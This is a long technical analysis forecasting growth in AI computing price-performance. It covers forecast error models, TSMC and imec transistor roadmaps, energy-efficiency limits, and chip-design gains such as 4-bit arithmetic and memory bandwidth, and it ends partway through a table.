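Cotra's 2020 forecast that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years means that computing per dollar would grow by 32% a year. The forecast was bolder than it now looks, because it assumed that progress would speed up. Cotra believed that computing per dollar had doubled every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked experienced forecasters about the same quantity. Their median answers imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, so computing per dollar grows 18% a year. The 90% range is 2.6 to 7.5 years, or growth of 31% to 10% a year. So far Cotra's forecast has been much closer, since even the fast end of the XPT range is below the 35% baseline and far below Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025.

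The XPT forecasters may still be right in the long run. Their halving time is an average over 2024 to 2050, and several of them expected physical limits and harder research problems to slow progress. A fast decade followed by a slow one could produce the same average. The difference matters because over 25 years a halving time of 2.5 years makes computation about 1,000 times cheaper, and one of 4.1 years makes it 68 times cheaper.

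The starting levels in these forecasts were less certain than the rates:

| Forecast | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4.0 × 10^17 |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| XPT median, for 2024 | 7.0 × 10^17 |

In the H100 example of the previous section, a dollar bought 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP for a renter in October 2025 and 1.9 × 10^18 for an owner who paid only for the chip and electricity. The XPT median was therefore close to the rental figure but far too low for the owner. Cotra's first figure was too low for both, and the second was too high for both. These comparisons could be off by perhaps a factor of two or three, because the forecasts may assume a different utilisation. But Cotra's revision was almost tenfold, equal to eight years of progress at Cotra's own rate, so a forecaster who gets the growth rate right can still be off by most of a decade if the starting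 price is wrong.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra was close on FLOP per dollar, relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox graded a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that extends Cotra's, comparing its inputs with Epoch AI's data. For hardware, Crox gives a range of 35% to 60% a year and uses the low end. Crox admits that the 35% is sensitive to the choice of years. It also doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's estimates that spending on training grew 2.6-fold a year and training computation 4.6-fold. Dividing the second by the first leaves a factor of about 1.8 a year for cheaper hardware and longer training runs together.

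How accurate Cotra's forecast was depends on where the true rate falls in Crox's range. Cotra's 32% a year compounds to a 4.0-fold gain over five years. That is very close to the 4.5-fold gain at 35% a year, but at 60% the gain would be 10.5-fold, more than twice what Cotra forecast.

### How far off the baseline could be

A growth rate needs a margin of error, which we can estimate from the record of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond treat the price of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the price moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The next year's move starts from wherever the shock left the price, so shocks accumulate, whereas an ordinary trend line assumes that the price will return to the line after a bad year.

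In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error is about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured as a standard deviation in logarithms. The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from estimating the drift from a limited record. It grows faster than the first as the horizon lengthens, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

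Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. They put themselves in a past year, used only the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They did this 6,391 times. The squared errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts but were about twice as large, because a good or bad year tends to spill over into the next. To allow for this they added a parameter θ, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors they observed. The variance then becomes

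K² × A ÷ (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

For a ten-year forecast of computing, the drift is 0.30, the natural logarithm of 1.35. The record from 2007 to 2025 gives m = 18. The published GPU trends don't include a value for K, but Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies also have larger shocks, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × drift. That gives a K of about 0.25, which seems about right for computing, since their own figures are 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips. In Epoch AI's series, chips bought in 2024 were 23% better per dollar than those of 2023, and those of 2025 were 91% better than those of 2024. This implies a K of about 0.31, though from only two changes.

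The calculation then runs as follows:

1. τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/18 = 15.6.
2. A = −1.26 + 2.59 × 15.6 = 39.0.
3. Dividing by 1 + θ², which is 1.40, gives 27.9, and the square root of that is 5.28.
4. Multiplying by K gives a standard deviation of 1.32 in logarithms.
5. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or 2.17, which is a factor of 8.8.

The central forecast of a 20-fold gain therefore has a 90% interval from 2.3-fold to about 175-fold. The middle half of the distribution runs from 8-fold to 49-fold.

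| Years ahead | Central gain at 35% a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5-fold | 1.2-fold to 17-fold |
| 10 | 20-fold | 2.3-fold to 175-fold |
| 20 | 400-fold | 11-fold to 15,000-fold |

Even with 50 years of data and the same K, the ten-year factor would fall only from 8.8 to about 6.8, because future shocks would still accumulate. With five years of data, it would be roughly 19, which is another reason to be wary of a trend that starts in 2023.

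These intervals may slightly overstate future progress. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose prices had not clearly fallen, so their sample leaves out some that stalled. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, the remaining technologies also tended to improve a little more slowly than the model predicted, although few series were long enough to test this.

A forecast based on production provides little independent check on one based on time. The production method uses Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors are highly correlated.

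Forecasters can also use the intervals to check the combined forecast later. If the four sources together imply a ten-year gain between 8-fold and 49-fold, the forecast is consistent with the historical record. A result outside that range needs a specific explanation, such as a physical limit or a new type of chip.

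## Estimating gains from better transistors

Better transistors currently add about 9% a year to price-performance, and this contribution will probably shrink to almost nothing sometime between 2031 and 2041. Most of the 35% baseline therefore has to come from other sources.

### Why shrinking stopped making chips faster

Until about 2005, a smaller transistor was also a faster and cooler one. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked out the rules with colleagues in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old size and lowers the voltage by the same factor:

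1. Each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7² = 0.49), so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. Each one switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast.
3. The energy of a switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage². It falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or about a third.
4. With a third of the energy per switch and 1.4 times as many switches per second, each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then give off the same heat as before.

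The new chip does almost three times as much work without getting hotter.

This stopped when the voltage could not go much lower. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature an ideal one leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts cut from its switching voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. If a manufacturer shrinks the features but keeps the voltage, twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast give off twice the heat. Designers instead use the extra transistors for more cores working in parallel, which is one reason GPUs kept improving after CPUs slowed down.

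### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, charges by the wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across that holds many chips. The price of a transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (transistors per wafer × yield)

where yield is the share of chips that work. The two newest process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology) in volume production are N3 and N2, which TSMC markets as 3 nm and 2 nm.

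TSMC keeps its wafer prices secret, so the inputs come from press reports. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts an N3 wafer at about $20,000 and gives both rumoured mark-ups for N2. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) puts N2 at 236 million transistors per mm². Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* says N2 is about 15% denser than N3, which implies 205 million per mm² for N3. A wafer's area is about 70,700 mm², and the table assumes a 70% yield for both nodes.

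| Node and wafer price | Working transistors per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| N3 at $20,000 | 10.2 trillion | $1.97 |
| N2 at $23,000 (15% more) | 11.7 trillion | $1.97 |
| N2 at $30,000 (50% more) | 11.7 trillion | $2.57 |

A transistor on N2 therefore costs either the same as on N3 or about 30% more. The two reports may both be right, but at different times. *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (董静), a later Chinese-language report, says N2 wafers start at $30,000 but cost only 10% to 20% more than N3 wafers, so the N3 price must have risen to at least $25,000. Wafer prices include TSMC's profit, and *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise advanced-node prices by another 5% to 10% in 2027.

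The comparison depends more on yield than on density. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports that TechInsights, which takes chips apart, puts N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimetre. A proportionally higher count for both nodes would make every transistor in the table cheaper but leave the ratio unchanged. If N2 yields 60% and the more mature N3 yields 80%, however, N2 transistors cost a third more relative to N3 than the table shows. The 90% yield for N2 in OC3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* applies only to small memory test chips.

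Transistor prices may have stopped falling long before N2. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found the cost per transistor has been flat since the 28 nm node of 2012. Early versions of this claim had weak support. Greg Yeric of ARM pointed out, in a talk that Cadence describes, that the charts behind them all came from one report, which modelled costs instead of observing them.

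Flat transistor costs have so far made little difference to buyers of AI chips. A wafer can be cut into about 63 pieces of silicon, called dies, the size of the H100's. At a 70% yield, a working die costs about $450 from a $20,000 wafer and $680 from a $30,000 one. The difference is less than 1% of the H100's $26,000 price, most of which pays for memory, packaging and profit. Buyers therefore still gain when each die does more work, even though its transistors are no cheaper. Flat transistor costs would matter much more if competition pushed chip prices down towards the cost of production.

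### Current roadmaps

Manufacturers plan three main changes to the transistor and its surroundings. The first, the "gate-all-around" transistor, is already on sale in N2. Its gate, which turns the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all four sides. The previous design, the FinFET, leaked more because its gate covered only three. The Belgian research organisation imec expects the new design to last at least three generations (*The near-term logic technology roadmap*).

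The next change is to deliver power from the back of the chip. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that power now enters from the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. Delivering it from the back wastes less power and frees space for signal wires. TSMC will do this in A16, a node for AI and other data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) says A16 will use 15% to 20% less power or run 8% to 10% faster than an improved N2, with 7% to 10% higher density. Volume production starts in 2027.

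A14, due in 2028, is a bigger step. According to TSMC, it will use 25% to 30% less power than N2 or run 10% to 15% faster, and it will fit 20% more transistors in the same area of a typical chip. A12 and A13 follow in 2029. A12 adds back-side power to A14, and TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink that saves 6% of the area.

Stacked transistors, or CFETs, come later. A CFET stacks the two complementary types of transistor used in logic circuits instead of placing them side by side. IBM announced a CFET process in June 2026 with a claimed 666 million transistors per square millimetre, according to *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*.

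imec's roadmap runs furthest ahead. The node names are marketing labels (A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, but nothing on the chip is that small). The useful figures are the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring gates, and the height of a standard cell, the small block from which designers build circuits. Multiplying them gives an area that tracks density. The pitches, heights and dates below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

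| Node | Year | Gate pitch × cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 × 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 (first likely CFET) | 2033 | 42 × 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density grows about 10% a year under this plan. Gate pitch barely changes after 2030, so nearly all the later gains depend on shorter cells and stacking. Whole chips will also gain less than this, because the on-chip memory that takes up much of their area has almost stopped shrinking, according to SemiWiki.

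The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers compile under the professional body IEEE, is more pessimistic. Its 2022 edition projects that gate pitch will fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, and that the shrinking of basic dimensions will "slow down and saturate around 2028".

### How past roadmaps turned out

New kinds of transistor usually arrive late. An earlier imec roadmap scheduled CFETs for 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*) and the A2 node for 2036 (Bits&Chips, *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*). The dates are now 2033 for CFETs and 2041 for A2. TSMC's A16 has slipped less, from 2026 to 2027.

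Roadmaps have also overestimated the size of the gains. A 2017 IRDS white paper projected that gate pitch would shrink to 24 nm and then stop, with traditional scaling ending by about 2024 (Merritt 2017, *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*; Global Sources, *Roadmap says CMOS ends 2024*). Gate pitch has stalled, but at about twice that distance. IEEE (2016) projected that the energy per switch would fall 36% with each node, over seven nodes from 2015 to 2030, which is an efficiency gain of about 20% a year. TSMC's power claims for A14 amount to a gain of 10% to 13% a year.

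Predictions that progress will stop completely have tended to be too pessimistic. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap showed leakage overtaking switching as the main use of power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted FinFETs, which leak orders of magnitude less, and a 2014 measurement that Ho and colleagues cite put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues more broadly that claimed physical limits often greatly understate how far devices could still shrink. A forecaster should therefore add several years to the expected arrival date of any new transistor type, but be slow to believe that a known obstacle will end progress.

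### Limits of size

*Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2022) estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. It found that process size (the "3 nm" in a node's name) and the number of cores explained almost all the variation in speed among 1,948 GPUs, then extended both trends to a limit. Process size would stop shrinking somewhere between about 3 nm and 0.7 nm, which is slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, down to roughly the lowest number in past GPUs. The median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 and 2033, respectively. The paper projected that growth would end between 2027 and 2035, with the best GPU reaching 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

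Chips released since then have stayed on the trend. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 3090 of 2020 reached 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s and the RTX 5090 of January 2025 reached 1.05 × 10^14. That is a doubling every 2.8 years, compared with 2.7 in the model. The best GPUs are already inside the predicted final range. Part of the gain came from raising the power limit from 350 to 575 watts, and power limits can't keep rising like that for long.

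The predicted dates are less reliable than this agreement suggests, because the model treats process size as if it were a physical length. On imec's timetable, the process label reaches 0.7 nm in 2033, when the gates will still be 42 nm apart. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out stacked chips and did not model heat directly. Their conversion to 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar is a mistake, because those figures are the output of a whole GPU over three years. Dividing by a price of $26,000 gives about 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

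### Limits of energy

Ho and colleagues instead estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could use for one FLOP. They added the energy that goes into switching transistors to the energy that goes into charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Input | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
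| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | Thermodynamic minimum plus a margin against errors |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier, up to one with heavy overheads |
| Capacitance of wires | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | About 2 today |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm today |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after converting to 16 bits. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate assumes that the chip does digital arithmetic with electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and loses the energy of every switching operation as heat. Reversible circuits, which would recover some of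 that energy, could in principle exceed this limit.

Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 for 1.4 times the power, a gain of 1.6-fold per joule in about two years. That matches the doubling every 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite, and leaves room for a further gain of roughly 130-fold before the central estimate of the limit. At the same pace, chips would reach that limit around 2043, or between 2037 and 2049 if the limit is one standard deviation lower or higher.

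Energy matters to a price forecast well before then. In the worked H100 example, a dollar of electricity buys about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, only 15 times the starting value of 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If energy efficiency stopped improving today, even free chips could not deliver the 20-fold gain that the baseline implies for the next ten years. At the central estimate of the efficiency limit, the ceiling would be about 3,000-fold, if the rest of the server improved as much as the chip.

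### Each gain takes more research

Progress could also slow because it becomes too expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) compared Moore's law with the research effort behind it, measured as the industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts kept growing about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold. Each unit of research effort therefore produced about 7% less progress every year, or about half as much after ten years.

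Density growth has since slowed as well. In Epoch AI's data for 2006 to 2021, the square of process size halved every 3.2 years, equivalent to density growth of 24% a year. On imec's current plan, density grows 10% a year. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes an industry in which "massive research efforts yield small incremental gains" even as demand booms.

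If research spending stopped growing now and its productivity kept falling at the old rate, the annual gain would fall from 9% to about 4.5% by 2036. The total gain over ten years would be 1.9-fold, instead of 2.4-fold if the annual gain stayed at 9%. An end to the AI boom could therefore slow transistor progress even if no physical limit were near.

### A yearly rate and a date for the slowdown

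TSMC's claims for A14 give a starting estimate of the rate. With 20% more transistors, each 10% to 15% faster, a chip of the same size does 1.32 to 1.38 times as much work. If heat is the constraint, a power saving of 25% to 30% allows 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per watt. A 1.35-fold gain over the three years between N2 and A14 is 10.5% a year.

More expensive wafers offset part of this gain. If silicon makes up 2% of an accelerator's price and wafers become 50% more expensive with each generation, the rate falls to 10.2%. If silicon makes up 10%, which is more plausible for a company that designs its own chips, it falls to 8.7%. A central estimate of 9% allows for some delay as well. The low case of about 4% is based on a gain of 25% every four years and the same 10% share. The high case of 13% is based on TSMC's best power figure, with no deduction for cost.

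The slowdown could come as early as 2031 if CFETs prove too expensive and A10 is the last node worth buying. It could come as late as 2041 if imec's schedule holds through A2. The central date of 2036 assumes that CFETs arrive late and are worth buying for only about a generation. After the slowdown, the table includes gains of 2% a year from small refinements.

| Case | Yearly gain until the slowdown | Slowdown | Gain by end of 2036 | Gain by end of 2046 |
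|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 2031 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Central | 9% | 2036 | 2.4-fold | 2.9-fold |
| High | 13% | 2041 | 3.4-fold | 6.9-fold |

The central 20-year figure is close to the factor of 3 that *Transformative AI and Compute* reports Cotra allowed for transistors, although Cotra's 20 years began in 2020. The other sources would have to add about 24% a year for price-performance to keep growing at the 35% baseline.

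## Estimating gains from chip design

Most of the progress in AI chips since 2012 has come from better designs, not smaller transistors, but designers can make many of those improvements only once. A reasonable forecast for the next ten years is a repeatable gain of about 10% a year, plus a one-time threefold gain as chips move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

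Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second on neural networks. Ten years later, the H100 could do 4,000 trillion. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split this gain into four factors in his 2023 keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning*. The shares below are calculated from the factors' logarithms, so they add up even though the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
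|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 8) | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 10% |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000, compared with 1,015 from the two speeds. The process factor works out to 9.6% a year, close to the 9% a year that TSMC's plans imply for better transistors.

A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, which is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. The factor for shorter numbers doubled to 32, the process factor rose to 3, and a new factor of 2 came from joining two dies in one package. The second die makes the chip faster but not obviously cheaper per FLOP, because the buyer pays for twice as much silicon.

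The split between number format and instructions depends on how one counts. The Next Platform's *A Peek Into The Future Of AI Inference At Nvidia* (2023) attributes a factor of only 4 to precision and 100 to architecture. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the number of bits by a factor of 4, but it cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of 16, because the hardware multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. Either way, design accounts for a factor of 400 and the process for 2.5.

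All these figures are peak speeds for one company's chips, and the comparison favors the newer ones because it uses 32-bit arithmetic for the K20X but 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity for the H100. At 16 bits without sparsity, the H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second, 250 times the K20X's 32-bit speed. Newer chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100, but only 37 times the performance per dollar.

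### Shorter numbers

A 4-bit number in Nvidia's NVFP4 format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To make so few values usable, the chip stores a shared 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so that a block of tiny values can still use the whole range. Each number therefore takes 4.5 bits on average.

Until recently, it was unclear whether developers could train large models this way. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 10 trillion tokens. Its final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was slightly more than 1.5% above that of an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored almost the same as the 8-bit one on a broad knowledge test (62.58% against 62.62%) but worse on coding (56.67% against 59.52%).

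In June 2026, Nvidia went much further with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia had no full 16-bit run for comparison, so it switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points in training and trained them a little longer. The gap in loss between these copies and the original averaged less than 0.4%.

Both runs kept about 15% of the network in higher precision, which seems to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best available techniques, but an 8-billion-parameter model still broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. They also found that the ranking of training methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests of formats with fewer than 4 bits are weak evidence.

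The layers left in higher precision reduce the gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share in higher precision ÷ its speed + share in 4 bits ÷ its speed)

Nvidia rates 4-bit arithmetic at four times the 16-bit speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85/4), or 2.8-fold, on the GB200 and 3.4-fold on the GB300. Running that 15% at 8 bits instead raises the speed-ups to 3.5-fold and 4.6-fold. A developer who already trains in 8 bits gets a speed-up of only 1.4- to 2.3-fold. Real gains will be somewhat smaller, since the attention calculations, which relate the words in a text to one another, also stay in higher precision.

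The largest future runs might not be able to use 4 bits throughout. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that rounding causes some error that more data and parameters cannot remove. This error matters more in bigger runs, where the other errors are smaller, so their formula recommends higher precision as budgets grow. But they fitted the formula to models of at most 0.9 billion parameters, and Nvidia's loss gap was smaller on its 550-billion-parameter model than on its smaller ones. A theoretical analysis, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), also finds that low precision need not cause an error that persists at scale. 4-bit training seems more likely than not to work at the frontier, with higher precision in sensitive layers.

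Running a finished model at 4 bits is easier than training one at 4 bits. For one model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 16-bit and 4-bit versions both scored 52.2% on a set of software repairs, while the 4-bit version lost about one point on hard science questions and 2.4 points on command-line tasks. Some developers use 4 bits only to save memory. According to the notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that model stores most of its weights in 4 bits but calculates in 8, so its arithmetic runs no faster than 8-bit arithmetic.

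Opinions differ on going below 4 bits. The Next Platform reported that Dally once doubted formats would get much shorter, because accuracy suffers. In a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) talk posted in June 2026, Dally expected to go "quite a bit less than four bits" but said the easy steps were over. According to the formula in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), fewer bits also make a model perform like one with fewer parameters, so developers would have to use part of the saving for extra parameters.

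### Matrix instructions and sparsity

Before a GPU can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by one 16-bit multiplication and addition.

Nvidia's tensor cores spread that energy overhead over a whole block of numbers. Their first version, in 2017, did 128 operations with a single instruction, which cut the overhead to about a quarter of the energy used for the useful work. On current GPUs it is about 11%. Eliminating the overhead entirely would therefore save only about another 10% of the combined energy, so the 12.5-fold gain can't happen again.

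Sparsity exploits the many weights in a neural network that are close to zero. The developer sets two out of every four weights to zero and retrains the rest to compensate. The chip then skips the zeros and doubles its peak speed. Irregular patterns of zeros would allow larger savings, but hardware works best when data arrive in a regular order. Dally spent four or five years on irregular patterns and described several of the resulting designs as bad ideas for this reason.

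The starting value for late 2026 doesn't include sparsity, so a forecaster can count the doubling from sparsity once for models that tolerate it. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token reduce computation in a different way, which counts as algorithmic progress.

### Specialised chips

*Transformative AI and Compute* describes how Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth divide computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Applications with enough demand and a fixed enough workload get specialized chips and keep improving quickly, while the rest stay on general-purpose processors and improve slowly. AI is clearly in the fast lane, but it may already have gained most of the benefit of specialized chips.

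A simple CPU uses 250 picojoules on an instruction that adds two 16-bit numbers, but the addition itself needs only 0.032. A specialised chip can remove nearly all of that overhead. A GPU with tensor cores has only 11% overhead left to remove. In Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally calls Nvidia's GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators", though Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

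The price advantage of Google's and Amazon's chips is poor evidence that specialisation itself can still bring large gains. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 1.9 times as much. But Google and Amazon don't pay Nvidia's margin on their own chips. If Nvidia charges two and a half times what a chip costs to make, an equally well-engineered chip bought at cost would offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar.

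The most specialised chips are built for a single model. A start-up called Taalas wires models into silicon, which avoids fetching their weights from memory. That could save a lot of energy, since reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules and multiplying it takes 3.7. But the chip becomes useless when its owner wants a different model. If such a chip would be five times as cheap per FLOP over a five-year life, it loses that whole advantage if the model is used for only one year.

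Less extreme designs carry less of this risk. Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years to design, and the full design cycle is about 18 months. In that time, researchers can change what the chip needs to do. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model combined a new attention method with many small specialist networks, and a chip hard-wired for the older kind of attention would have run it badly. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to shorten the design cycle to weeks, which would make specialised chips less risky.

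Specialisation also depends on better transistors. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) summarises work by Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, who argue that designers get much of the benefit by finding the best use for each new transistor budget. Once the budget stops growing, they run out of better arrangements and hit an "accelerator wall". A forecast should therefore assume that design progress slows some time after transistor progress does.

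### Memory and links between chips

Faster arithmetic helps only if data arrive quickly enough. The table's figures for the H100 and B200 come from Dally's slides, and those for the A100 come from slides hosted by ACM, a computing society. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Memory, trillion bytes per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
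| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,000 | 3.4 | 294 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 8.0 | 313 |

From 2020 to 2024, speed grew 68% a year and memory bandwidth 41%. Nearly all of this gap opened with the move to the H100, and bandwidth almost kept pace with speed in the move to the B200. Over the long run, bandwidth per dollar still grows only about 8% a year.

For example, memory limits how fast a language model can write for a single user. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 31 billion bytes. A B200's memory can supply that amount about 260 times a second, so each chip can support at most 260 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic. With 16-bit weights, the limit would be 73. Shorter formats therefore help even when arithmetic isn't the constraint, without any change in the memory itself.

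Training speed also rises less than peak speed, though the gap is smaller. In the MLPerf training tests, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in its first results. Software improvements alone had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast, so the new hardware accounts for about a 2.7-fold gain, compared with a 3.2-fold rise in peak speed.

Links between chips can slow down a large model in the same way. Models made of many specialist networks send huge amounts of data between chips. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) explains that communication takes less time than computation within each layer, so DeepSeek can hide the communication time by doing both at once. Suppose a layer needs 10 milliseconds of computation and 8 of communication. Overlapping them cuts the layer's total time from 18 milliseconds to 10. Doubling the chip's speed then cuts computation to 5 milliseconds, but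 the layer still takes 8 because communication is no faster.

Advanced packaging eases the problem by shortening the distance data travels. It places several dies and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. The two halves of a B200 exchange 10 trillion bytes a second, more than five times the rate at which the chip can exchange data with other GPUs. Short wires also save energy. According to Dally's figures, reading a word from a small memory next to the arithmetic takes 5 picojoules, compared with 50 from a large memory across the chip and 640 from memory outside the chip.

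Optical links could speed up communication between chips over longer distances. Fast signals fade in copper cables, so the cables have to be short, which is partly why Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into one cabinet. Chips usually communicate far more slowly beyond the cabinet. In Nvidia's H100 servers, each GPU's connection to the wider network runs at a tenth or less of its local link speed. Light in optical fiber fades much less than signals in copper, so optical links built close to the chip could let many cabinets work more like one.

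Better memory and links raise utilisation, or stop it from falling as arithmetic gets faster, but they don't raise the peak speed of a transistor circuit. If they lifted utilisation from 40% to 60%, the gain would be 1.5-fold. A forecaster should count that gain either here or in the utilisation figure, but not in both.

### Repeatable and one-time gains

Two comparisons suggest how fast design improves once the one-time gains are removed. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200 offers 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, which began shipping about four and a half years earlier. That is 25% a year, or 14% after removing the 9.6% that Dally attributes to the manufacturing process. Both chips have tensor cores, and the measure excludes gains from using shorter numbers. The 35% baseline gives a similar figure of about 13% a year after removing the gains from tensor cores and better transistors.

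Some of that residual came from letting chips use more power. Dally's 5,000-fold gain in speed came with only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so power per package rose fourfold. Power can't keep rising indefinitely, so 10% is a safer central rate than 13% or 14%.

| Source of gain | Past gain | Room left | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32-fold, 2012–2024 | 2- to 4.5-fold, starting from 16 bits | Once |
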